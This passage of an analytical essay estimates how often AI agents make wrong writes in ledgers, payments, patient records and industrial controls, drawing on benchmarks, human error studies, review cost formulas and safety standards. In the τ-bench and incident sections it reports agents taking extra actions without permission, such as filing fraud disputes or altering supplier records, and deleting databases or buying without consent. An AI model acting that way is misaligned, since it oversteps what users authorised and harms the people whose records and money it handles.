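A long history might lower a model's accuracy because of its length or because of the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a text full of wrong answers is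 likely to continue with another.

Larger models were no less prone to this. But Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every previous answer was wrong. Telling a model to check its earlier work gave mixed results. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark, though they admit that such judgments are subjective. Their main task also leaves the agent no choice of actions. On that task, however, GPT-5 with written reasoning added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which by the product rule implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

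*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a task more like bookkeeping. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time without written reasoning. For each record, it had to keep a running count, add two numbers, copy a code and flag the record if the code had appeared before.

Only one of the three skills got worse during a run. The count was right in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and errors in the sum and the code stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. But the chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. By the end, 19 of the 20 runs contained at least one such mistake, compared with about 11 expected at the early rate. Part of the increase came from codes that had last appeared 150 or more records earlier. The rest came from false alarms, in which the model flagged a new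 record as a duplicate. Across all runs, there was one false alarm in the first half and 39 in the second. An accounts-payable agent that relied on its own memory like this would pay some invoices twice and leave others unpaid.

When Serval secretly added 10 to the counter partway through, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs without ever correcting it. Reminding the model of the true count before each record fixed the problem within two steps. One wrong value can therefore make every later result wrong, even if the model performs each later step perfectly. An outside source of the correct value can stop this with little effort.

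### Where failed runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", traced the causes of failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the final failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record, such as a search result or a message from another agent, contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases.

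A separate copy of Claude annotated each run by filling in a form with 38 fields, and it reported high confidence in only 38 of the 95 cases. In 37 of the 88 runs compared with human labels, Claude placed the origin of the error before the step that people had marked as decisive. Claude was told to find the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, while the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it, so this may not be a disagreement. But looking for the earliest fault does push the median towards the start of the run.

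An early origin also doesn't show that agents make more mistakes at the beginning. If errors arrive at a constant rate and a run is long enough to make several likely, the first one will usually come early. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice contradicting evidence and recover. Most of the tasks involved answering research questions, so the percentages may differ for agents that write to ledgers.

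Some of the failures were not caused by accumulated errors. In 26 of 58 runs from one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written.

### How all of this can be true

The results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Averages over many documents or tasks decline slowly because the difficult cases fail first and, in some settings, agents repair their own mistakes. At the same time, the error rate within one session can rise if the model sees its past mistakes or has to remember more and more. The model always saw its earlier wrong answers in the running-sum task, but not in DELEGATE-52, where every edit began in a fresh session and the model saw only the damaged document.

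The tasks also differ in how much each step depends on earlier steps. In a running total or the month-end close, each step builds on the previous ones, while payments to different suppliers are mostly separate.

Self-conditioning could multiply the accounts-payable agent's errors. Suppose the agent starts each day with an error rate of 0.1%, and its first mistake raises the rate to 1% for the rest of the session. (The tenfold increase is invented.) If the agent handles all 2,000 writes in one session, its chance of an error-free day is still 14%, as the product rule predicts, but the expected number of wrong writes rises from 2 a day to about 12. If the operator starts a new session every 100 writes, the expected number falls to about 3.

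An agent that starts a fresh session in the afternoon has no memory of the morning's invoices, so it can't recognise a duplicate of one. It would have to look up each invoice number in the ledger, which is safer than relying on its memory anyway.

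## How often do AI agents make wrong writes today?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable per-write error rate for agents doing ordinary work in live systems. Most available figures come from tests, and nearly all count failed tasks rather than wrong writes. The best agents of late 2026 fail between a fifth and a half of hard business tasks, so at least several per cent of their writes on those tasks are probably wrong. The error rate on routine work should be much lower, but there is little public evidence of how much lower.

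### Office and customer-service records

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. Typical tasks were refunding part of an order and giving an employee access to an application. Another language model played the customer or employee, and a program compared the final database with the intended one. Any wrong, missing or extra change counted as a failure. Each model tried each task 20 times.

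| Model | Success on a single try | Tasks passed on all 20 tries | Tasks passed on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 6.1% |

Claude Opus 5's errors are correlated. It passed 241 of the 507 tasks (48%) 20 times in a row. If it had a 66.5% chance on every try at every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them. The 106 tasks it never passed account for 62% of its failed runs.

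GPT-5.4 succeeds almost as often on a single try, but its failures are spread over many more tasks. An operator would usually prefer Claude's more concentrated failures, because a person can take over the kinds of task that always fail once someone has identified them.

These figures count failed tasks, but a rough estimate of wrong writes is possible. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.59 calls per run to tools that change records, and it failed 33.5% of its runs. Across 12 models, 99% of failed runs did not leave the database in the intended state. If each failed run contained exactly one wrong write, the per-write error rate would be 0.335/3.59, or about 9%. The true rate on these tasks is probably higher, because a failed run can contain several wrong writes.

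At a 9% error rate, the accounts-payable agent would make about 45,000 wrong writes a year, and no company would keep it. This rate does not apply to ordinary invoices, because entering a plain invoice from a regular supplier is much easier than the tasks tested. Those tasks come with policies of up to 3,700 words, and the simulated users hold back some facts until the agent asks for them.

Li and colleagues also examined almost 80,000 failed runs. Of these, 78% had at least one field with the wrong value, 43% had an unwanted extra change, and 25% were missing an expected change. Many runs had more than one of these problems. In 67% of failures, the agent changed something, finished normally and received no error message from its last tool call, so most of these failures would look like successes to anyone who read only the end of the run.

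In the paper, 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures carry the label "wrong state update". Each failure gets only one label, and this one applies only when a run has no unrepaired tool error, missing action or incomplete reply to the user, so the 2% is not a wrong-write rate.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models on 224 tasks in Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and failed an agent if it made any change the task didn't explain. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, passed 76% of the tasks. It earned 88% of the available points when each required change counted separately, even though a single unexpected change lost it every point for that task. The agents had to work out how to use each service without documentation, and giving them the relevant pages raised the average pass rate by 7 percentage points. None of the models was among the strongest of its time, so the results are weak evidence about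 the best agents today.

### The τ-bench family

τ-bench and its successors have become the usual yardstick for customer-service agents. They popularised a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of k tries at the same task. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that it succeeds on at least one, which matters much less when each try changes a real record.

The older tasks are now fairly easy. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page gives a best score of 80.0% on the airline tasks as of 20 November 2026. The newer banking tasks are harder. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an agent must find the bank's rules among 698 documents and then make an average of 9.5 tool calls. Sierra sells customer-service agents, but anyone can run its test. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on one try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4%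 and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* leaderboard has newer scores, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%.

These scores all count failed tasks, but some of the failures are clearly wrong writes. Sierra found that many models complete the expected actions correctly and then take extra, seemingly helpful actions without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card. An accounts-payable agent that did the same might pay an invoice correctly and then clean up the supplier's record without permission.

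### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents' accuracy has improved much faster than their reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics. Consistency means getting the same outcome each time, by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness means coping with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety means rule violations are rare and mild.

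The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks had faulty answer keys or unclear instructions. Each model ran each task five times and did further runs under altered conditions.

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1 because it is perfectly consistent. A useless agent can therefore rate as highly reliable on this measure, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

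On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges slightly overstate how much less agents differ in reliability than in accuracy, because the two scales are unrelated and the overall score is partly an average of robustness scores that were already close to their maximum. The consistency scores are better evidence, with the agent at 80.0% accuracy scoring 0.77 and one at 27.6% accuracy scoring 0.76.

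The closest measure of wrong writes here is the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule, for example by changing a booking without authority or charging the wrong amount. This share was between 1% and 6% for the six agents with the highest overall reliability. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks, which is a concern for anyone planning to automate payments. However, a language model judged the violations, and some may have been procedural errors that left no wrong record.

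### Ledgers

Recent accounting tests are consistent with AccountingBench, in which models failed to close a real company's books. The newer tests also suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main problem.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct complete journal entries, which list the accounts a transaction increases or decreases and by how much, from evidence of cryptocurrency transactions. Even with three tries per task, the best model got a fully correct result on only 56.8% of tasks. On the best of the three tries, the asset quantities were right every time and the money amounts were right 97.8% of the time. The remaining errors were mostly wrong accounts and missing lines. Because each task asks for the entry itself, a failed task is close to a wrong write. An entry with the right amount in the wrong account is likely to be a silent error.

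*FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on 710 sets of accounting documents, and the best got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. Some of the wrong balance sheets came from correct entries that the model had added up incorrectly, which wouldn't be a problem in the accounts-payable office because its ledger software does the adding. Wrong citations are more serious. On one part of the test, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong source documents, and urging the models to cite carefully changed this by only 1.4 percentage points. A wrong citation doesn't alter the balance, but it would mislead an auditor or a later check for duplicate invoices.

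The other two tests measure something broader than entries. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used 160 tasks that include reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 56.4%, based on how many of the experts' grading criteria it met. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI companies, built the test with Ramp, which sells expense-management software.

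*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) counts failed audit tasks and includes the most recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of tasks on one try and 44% on all eight tries. The same two rates were 44% and 13% for GPT-6 Astra, and 29% and almost zero for Kimi K3. If tries were independent, a model with a 69% success rate would pass all eight only about 5% of the time, far below the 44% observed, so here too the same tasks tend to fail repeatedly. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of tasks at least once in eight tries, which means many of its failures were on tasks it could complete.

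These tests were built to be difficult, since a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them, and none resembles a day of ordinary invoices. Agents' error rate on routine entries, which is the figure an accounts-payable office needs most, is probably far lower than any of these figures.

### Patient records

The best-known test of agents in medical records, *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), is now rather old. It gave models 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 85% of the tasks that only required looking something up but 54% of those that required an action, such as ordering a test. A failed task did not necessarily involve a wrong write. Current models would probably score much higher, though they may well still do worse at writing than at reading.

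Research on AI-written clinical notes comes closer to measuring errors per write. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. Of those sentences, 1.47% were not supported by the consultation, and the clinicians judged 44% of these errors to be major. The notes also left out information they should have included from 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

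At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. A doctor still has to sign the note, so how many of these errors become wrong writes depends on how carefully the doctor reads it.

### Networks and industrial controls

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) measured the damage that agents do to services they were not supposed to touch. They built an emulated network of about 25 devices shared by many customers' services, and varied only the interface through which the agent made changes. One task was to add two sites to a customer's network, move two others and remove one. An agent typing raw commands failed on all six attempts. The same model succeeded on all six when it could submit a structured request that other software validated, carried out, and reversed if something went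 wrong.

In Bracciale and colleagues' tests, every run with every interface left all existing services intact, which they call a damage-free run rate of 100%. This is the only apparently clean result in this section, but it rests on just 88 runs, with between 4 and 20 for each combination of task and interface. Even pooled, 88 runs without damage can't rule out a damage rate of 3%. Bracciale and colleagues set the standard for a deployable agent at about 1 damaging run in 100,000.

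The network's design also made damage difficult because it kept each customer's services separate, so a mistake for one customer could not easily affect another. Agents that ran into trouble also tended to give up. A firewall with a single set of rules for everyone would be a harder test. "Damage-free" attempts could still include wrong writes. On every attempt at the site-changing task, the agent with raw commands set up only about 85% of the required connections, so the existing services kept working but the new configuration was wrong.

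Other tests are less relevant to how often agents make wrong writes. Hugging Face's *ITBench-AA* page reports a best score of 47% at finding the causes of faults in cloud systems, but a wrong diagnosis changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Toloka, a vendor, tested models from 2025 in *TAU manufacturing*, a simulated manufacturing business made up of nine small databases. The best model passed 44% of tasks on one try. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 60% of tasks at least once in five tries but only 6% all five times.

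No published study appears to report how often a language-model agent chooses a wrong setpoint on equipment in a live plant. Plant operators have good reasons not to experiment, and a company that does has little reason to publish its mistakes. The methods used for office software also wouldn't transfer easily. Comparing a database before and after a task can't show that a valve opened two minutes late, because the final state is the same.

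### What agents do in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what companies actually ask agents to do, which tests on chosen tasks don't show. It examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

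The second figure is an upper bound on human involvement. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human when there was none. So at least about a quarter of the calls had no human involved. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks, at 67% of calls, than on the simplest ones, at 87%.

Finance and accounting still make up only 4.0% of tool calls, compared with about half for software engineering, according to Anthropic's breakdown by field as reproduced by Cosmic, a software company.

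At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 500,000 actions a year would take 4,000 irreversible ones, or 16 per working day. If it got 0.1% of those wrong, it would make four irreversible mistakes a year. An accounts-payable agent would probably make more, because Anthropic's sample is full of file reads and code edits, whereas this agent's 500,000 actions are all writes and many are payments. If 400 of its 2,000 daily writes send money, 20% are hard to reverse, or 100,000 a year. The same error rate would then produce 100 wrong payments a year.

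Anthropic did not measure how many of the calls were mistaken. It also could not tell whether an action took place in a live system or in a test, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests. The study's large count of calls is useful as the denominator of an error rate, but the study has no count of errors.

### Why incident lists can't supply a rate

Collections of incidents list errors, such as an agent buying something without the user's consent or deleting a company's database, but nobody knows how many actions the agents took in total. Fifty known incidents in a year would mean one per million writes if agents made 50 million writes, or one per hundred million if they made 5 billion, and both totals are plausible.

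The count of errors is unreliable too. Dramatic errors such as a deleted database make the news, but people rarely even complain about small ones such as a wrong due date. Unnoticed errors are missing almost by definition, and companies seldom publish the errors they do find. The trend in reported incidents is an equally poor guide to the error rate. If reported incidents double while the number of writes triples, the rate of reported incidents per write falls by a third.

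Dividing the number of incidents on a public list by the number of actions in a sample from a company like Anthropic doesn't give a valid error rate. The list covers many companies' agents and includes only incidents that came to light, while Anthropic's sample covers one company's models for a few months. Incident lists are still worth keeping for learning what can go wrong and how bad it can get.

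### How often do people get it wrong?

People also make wrong writes, and clinical research has unusually good data on how often, because researchers routinely check their databases against the original records. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza and colleagues combined results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008.

| Method | Share of fields wrong | Errors in 500,000 fields |
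|---|---|---|
| A person reads a medical record and extracts the data | 6.57% | 32,850 |
| A machine scans paper forms | 0.74% | 3,700 |
| One person types in data from a form | 0.29% | 1,450 |
| Two people type in the same data and someone resolves the differences | 0.14% | 700 |

Error rates in the individual studies ranged from 2 to 2,784 per 10,000 fields, so these averages hide wide variation. Still, people who had to find the right value in a medical record averaged more than 20 times as many errors per field as people who typed what was in front of them.

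These rates are per field, and one write can fill several fields. If a clerk gets each field wrong 0.29% of the time and an invoice entry has five fields, about 1.4% of entries will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent. A person typing invoices therefore exceeds a per-write error rate of 0.1%, and it would be odd to call an agent unfit just because it makes some mistakes.

The 9% comes from difficult tasks with long policies, and nobody has reported how well clerks do on the same tasks, so the clerks' lower rate of 1.4% doesn't show that agents are worse either. Extracting data from medical records is probably a closer comparison, and people doing that work get 6.57% of fields wrong. An accounts-payable office could make a fairer comparison by checking a few thousand of its clerks' past entries against the invoices, then doing the same for the agent.

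## How low does the error rate need to be?

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a wrong write can do. The accounts-payable office might reasonably accept one error in 1,000 ledger entries but only one in 20,000 changes to suppliers' bank details. For a plant controller whose mistakes could injure people, the limit can be a few in a billion.

### An annual budget for errors

The simplest way to set a limit is to start from the tolerable frequency, the number of harmful wrong writes per year that the operator is prepared to accept. Dividing this by the number of writes per year gives the maximum error rate:

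maximum p = tolerable harmful writes per year / total writes per year

Suppose the accounts-payable agent's 500,000 annual writes consist of 398,000 ledger entries, 100,000 payments and 2,000 changes to bank details. The tolerable frequencies below are examples, but a finance director could set real ones the same way.

| Kind of write | Writes per year | Tolerable wrong writes | Maximum p |
|---|---|---|---|
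| Ledger entry | 398,000 | 400 a year | 0.1% |
| Payment | 100,000 | 10 a year | 0.01% |
| Change to bank details | 2,000 | 1 in ten years | 0.005% |

The total should include only writes that could cause the harm in question. If one bad change to bank details is acceptable every ten years, dividing it by all 5 million writes in that time (500,000 a year) gives a limit of 2 in 10 million, which is useless for judging how well the agent handles bank details.

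The limit also depends on volume. If the company makes twice as many payments and still accepts only ten wrong ones a year, the maximum error rate falls to 0.005%. The same agent may therefore be good enough one year and not the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to human review, arguing that a percentage doesn't define a policy until someone works out how many cases people will have to handle. Flagging 5% of the agent's writes means 100 reviews a day, or five hours' work at three minutes each.

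The budget has to cover any further errors that the original ones cause. If these further errors double the total, as in the earlier example, the limit on original errors is half as high. But the budget applies to the residual error rate, which is the rate after all safeguards have acted. If safeguards reliably stopped 90% of wrong payments in time, the agent's own error rate on payments could be 0.1% instead of 0.01%.

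### When does a check pay for itself?

Let c be the cost of reviewing one write, L the loss if a wrong write gets through, and h the reviewer's catch rate. Without review, the expected loss per write is pL. With review, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − h)pL. Review is therefore cheaper when

p > c/(hL).

Suppose a review costs $2 and catches half of all errors. If a wrong write costs $500, review pays for itself only when the error rate is above 0.8%. If a wrong write costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.008%. For an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, reviewing the $500 write would raise the expected cost from $0.50 to $2.25. Reviewing the $50,000 write would cut it from $50 to $27.

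The p in this formula should be the error rate for the type of write in question. In the earlier example, the agent got 1.81% of foreign-currency writes wrong but only 0.01% of routine ones. With $500 at stake, the foreign-currency writes are worth checking, but if you used the overall average of 0.1%, you would check nothing.

The same idea appears in Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that can either classify an input or reject it. Chow's rule, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, is to reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. In the notation used here, the condition is p > c/L, which is the formula above with a reviewer who catches every error.

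*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when its probability estimates are wrong. Language models often estimate their own accuracy badly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. When given the likely accuracy of each prediction, GPT-5-mini usually acted once it exceeded 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Without that information, the models' implied estimates of their own accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, although their true accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

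DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to compare the expected costs step by step. It made the right choice almost every time when it had the likely accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it had to estimate it. An operator would therefore do better to measure p and set the threshold than to leave both to the agent.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as cases accumulate. If a heavy workload cuts the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 10%, the threshold for the $500 write rises from 0.8% to 4%. Sending more writes to the reviewer can therefore make each review less worthwhile.

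Reviewers can introduce errors too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) bases its break-even rule on the error rate that remains after review, whatever the source of the errors. Suppose the agent gets 10 entries in 100,000 wrong. If the reviewer catches 5 of those errors but introduces an error into one of every 2,000 correct entries, the review adds about 50 errors, and the company would be better off without it even if it were free.

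If all writes carry the same risk and errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that partial review can be cheapest if errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In one example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action starts at about a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

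### A poor reviewer doesn't make the agent acceptable

The break-even formula can mislead because a less effective reviewer raises the threshold. If the reviewer approves almost everything and catches only 1% of errors, the threshold for the $50,000 payment rises from 0.008% to 0.4%. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% is then below the threshold, so review costs more than it saves.

This review costs $2 per payment and prevents only $0.50 of expected loss, so it isn't worth doing. That doesn't mean the agent can safely make these payments alone, because the expected loss without review is still $50 per payment, or $500,000 a year if there are 10,000 such payments. The company could find a better check, improve the agent or have people make the payments.

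A review can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. With a 50% catch rate, the company would pay $20,000 for reviews and cut its expected annual loss from $500,000 to $250,000, which may still be more than it can accept.

The company should therefore set a separate limit on the residual loss before it calculates whether review is worth its cost. Lonkar proposes a maximum error rate for each critical kind of information, such as amounts and account identifiers, and allows the operator to minimise costs only within those limits. If no review policy meets them, the system doesn't qualify for unsupervised work. This seems right to me, because otherwise a company could justify autonomy by hiring worse reviewers.

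### Why average losses mislead

Suppose the agent makes 500 wrong writes a year that cost about $40 each to fix, for a total of $20,000. It also sends $2 million to a fraudster once every ten years on average. The expected loss is $220,000 a year, 91% of it from the rare payment. But the company sees only the $20,000 loss in about nine years out of ten, so an estimate based on one ordinary year would be far too low. Removing 90% of the $40 errors would reduce the expected loss by only 8%.

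The expected loss also doesn't show whether the company could survive the bad year. A small firm might manage a steady loss of $220,000 a year but go bankrupt after losing $2 million at once.

Average accuracy has a similar problem. Lonkar proves that, for any weighted average of several scores, one system can beat another overall while doing worse on the score that matters most. For example, if amounts carry 10% of the weight, a system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 90%, which beats a system that is 85% accurate on everything. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

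It is therefore better to set a separate limit for each severity class. The class should depend on how the record is used, because the same field can matter much more in one use than in another. In Lonkar's example, a date is moderately important in a search index but critical when it determines a legal filing deadline. The accounts-payable office should probably also divide its payments by size, since a $50 error and a $2 million one count equally toward a limit of ten wrong payments a year.

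### Safety levels for physical controls

Engineers already have numerical targets for equipment that can injure people. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. For safety functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures. For functions needed no more than once a year, such as many emergency shutdowns, each level limits the average chance that the function fails when it is needed.

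| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous writes allowed at 60 writes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% | 17 to 170 in a billion |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% | 1.7 to 17 in a billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.17 to 1.7 in a billion |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.017 to 0.17 in a billion |

The last column divides the hourly limits by 60, for an agent that changes a setpoint once a minute. At level 2, only about 2 in a billion to 2 in 100 million of the agent's writes can be dangerous. If 0.1% were dangerous, the agent would exceed even the looser limit by a factor of 60,000. The limits apply only to dangerous errors, so if one wrong setpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, the overall error rate can be a thousand times higher, between about 2 in a million and 2 in 100,000.

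An engineer might object that these targets don't apply to the agent, because they are meant for safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. An agent that adjusts a reactor's temperature to save energy isn't performing a safety function. A separate system, usually without any AI, shuts the reactor down if it gets too hot.

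This objection is largely correct, but the agent's error rate still affects how good the separate system must be. Suppose a plant's safety target allows one explosion in 5,000 years, and emergencies that could cause an explosion happen once every ten years. The shutdown system can then fail in no more than one in 500 emergencies, or 0.2% of the time, which is level 2. If the agent's bad setpoints raise the rate to one emergency a year, the shutdown system can fail only 0.02% of the time, which is level 3. At 60 writes an hour, one emergency a year corresponds to one dangerous setpoint in about 526,000 writes. That error rate would be excellent for office work, but the plant would still need a better shutdown system.

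Rabanser and colleagues also point out that a conventional failure rate requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stable operating conditions, and that agents usually lack all three. An hourly failure rate measured during one month's production may be a poor predictor of the next month's, when the raw materials and instructions have changed.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, addresses some of these problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI partly by its role. Usage level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. An agent that changes setpoints probably belongs in this level. Level D covers AI that is separated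 and controlled well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

The report also divides AI technology by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, and class II needs additional methods. For class III, according to the report, no methods known when it was written would reduce the risk enough, except at usage level D, where existing standards are enough. The report places deep-learning models in class II or III, and a general-purpose language model would be hard to fit into class II. Plant operators therefore have a strong reason to keep the agent away from anything that affects safety, because there is no accepted way yet to prove that it is reliable enough.

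Standards committees are now developing requirements from this work. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project covers the first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification whose scope includes conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes. The 61508 Association expects a new edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. BSI's draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software, and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It also allows safety integrity levels to apply to the hardware that runs class III software, but certifying the hardware doesn't make the agent running on it safe.

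### Is human accuracy good enough?

A simpler standard would be to accept an agent if it makes no more errors than the people who did the job before. The company already tolerates its clerks' errors, and rejecting an agent that makes fewer would leave more errors in the ledger. The company also wouldn't have to choose a tolerable frequency of errors, which can feel arbitrary.

But the fair comparison is between the clerks with their usual checks and the agent with its own, so the clerks' raw error rate may be the wrong benchmark. By the earlier estimate, clerks get about 1.4% of five-field invoice entries wrong, 14 times the limit for ledger entries in the budget above. That budget may be too strict, or other people may catch most of the clerks' errors before they do harm. Regardless of that comparison, a law or contract may already set the acceptable error rate.

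An agent and a clerk with the same error rate can also cause different amounts of harm. A clerk's typing errors are mostly scattered, while an agent's errors can share a cause and occur together. The agent may also make kinds of mistakes that clerks rarely make, such as changing a supplier's record without permission. A comparison with people should therefore cover each severity class separately and include the worst days as well as the average.

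The acceptable error rate also depends on volume. If agents are so cheap that the company makes ten times as many writes, agents that match the clerks' error rate will make ten times as many errors. The company may accept that if the extra writes are useful, but the extra volume does not by itself raise the number of errors it can tolerate in a year.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for judging how well people and AI perform together rather than judging agents alone. If a laboratory researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, they both miss only 6%, provided that their errors are independent. In the worst case, the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, and the pair still miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone. This is a good argument for having an agent check the clerks' entries, but a much weaker one for replacing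 the clerks, because nobody would then be left to catch what the agent misses.

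## What error rates do finance, government, medicine and industry already accept?

Existing error limits are looser than one might expect. In the United States, customers can dispute up to 0.5% of a company's bank debits as unauthorised before the company breaches the industry's threshold, and from 2028 a state can get almost 6% of its food-benefit dollars wrong without paying for it. But few of these limits measure p, the chance that a single write is wrong. Some are only the rate that triggers an investigation, which can be many times the normal rate.

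### Bank debits

Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which US banks use for direct deposits and direct debits. A debit takes money from someone else's account, as when a gym collects its monthly fee. The receiving bank returns a debit if the account holder never authorised it or the account doesn't exist. Nacha (2025) gives three limits on the share of a company's debits that are returned. Nacha's *ACH Network Risk and Enforcement Topics* compares these limits with network-wide averages, but only for 2013.

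| Kind of return | What it counts | Limit | Network average in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The account holder disputes the debit | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Administrative | The account details are wrong or out of date | 3% | 0.33% |
| Overall | Any reason, including a lack of funds | 15% | 1.42% |

Each rate covers the previous 60 days or two calendar months. In Nacha's example, a company sends 100,000 debits in April and May and 500 come back as unauthorised, a rate of exactly 0.5%. If a company's rate goes above 0.5%, its bank has to report to Nacha and bring the rate down. Banks have ten days to answer Nacha's inquiries, according to Nacha's *DFI Checklists for Implementation* (2019).

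If a company's rate exceeds 3% or 15%, Nacha may open an inquiry, but the excess is not automatically a violation. After the inquiry, a panel of industry experts may order the bank to reduce the company's rate. A fine is possible only at the end of a separate enforcement proceeding.

A company can be within Nacha's limits and still be doing very badly, for example if 0.4% of its payments are unauthorised. When Nacha lowered the limit on unauthorised payments from 1% to 0.5%, it explained that even 0.5% would indicate bad practices, because it was more than 16 times the network average of 3 in 10,000. That average is a better guide to what banks and their customers ordinarily tolerate.

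Return rates also include some debits that weren't errors and leave out some that were. If a customer has no money in the account, the returned debit counts towards the 15% even though the company did nothing wrong. If the company takes the wrong amount and the customer never notices, the debit isn't returned and the error isn't counted. Silent errors like this are also missing from failure logs.

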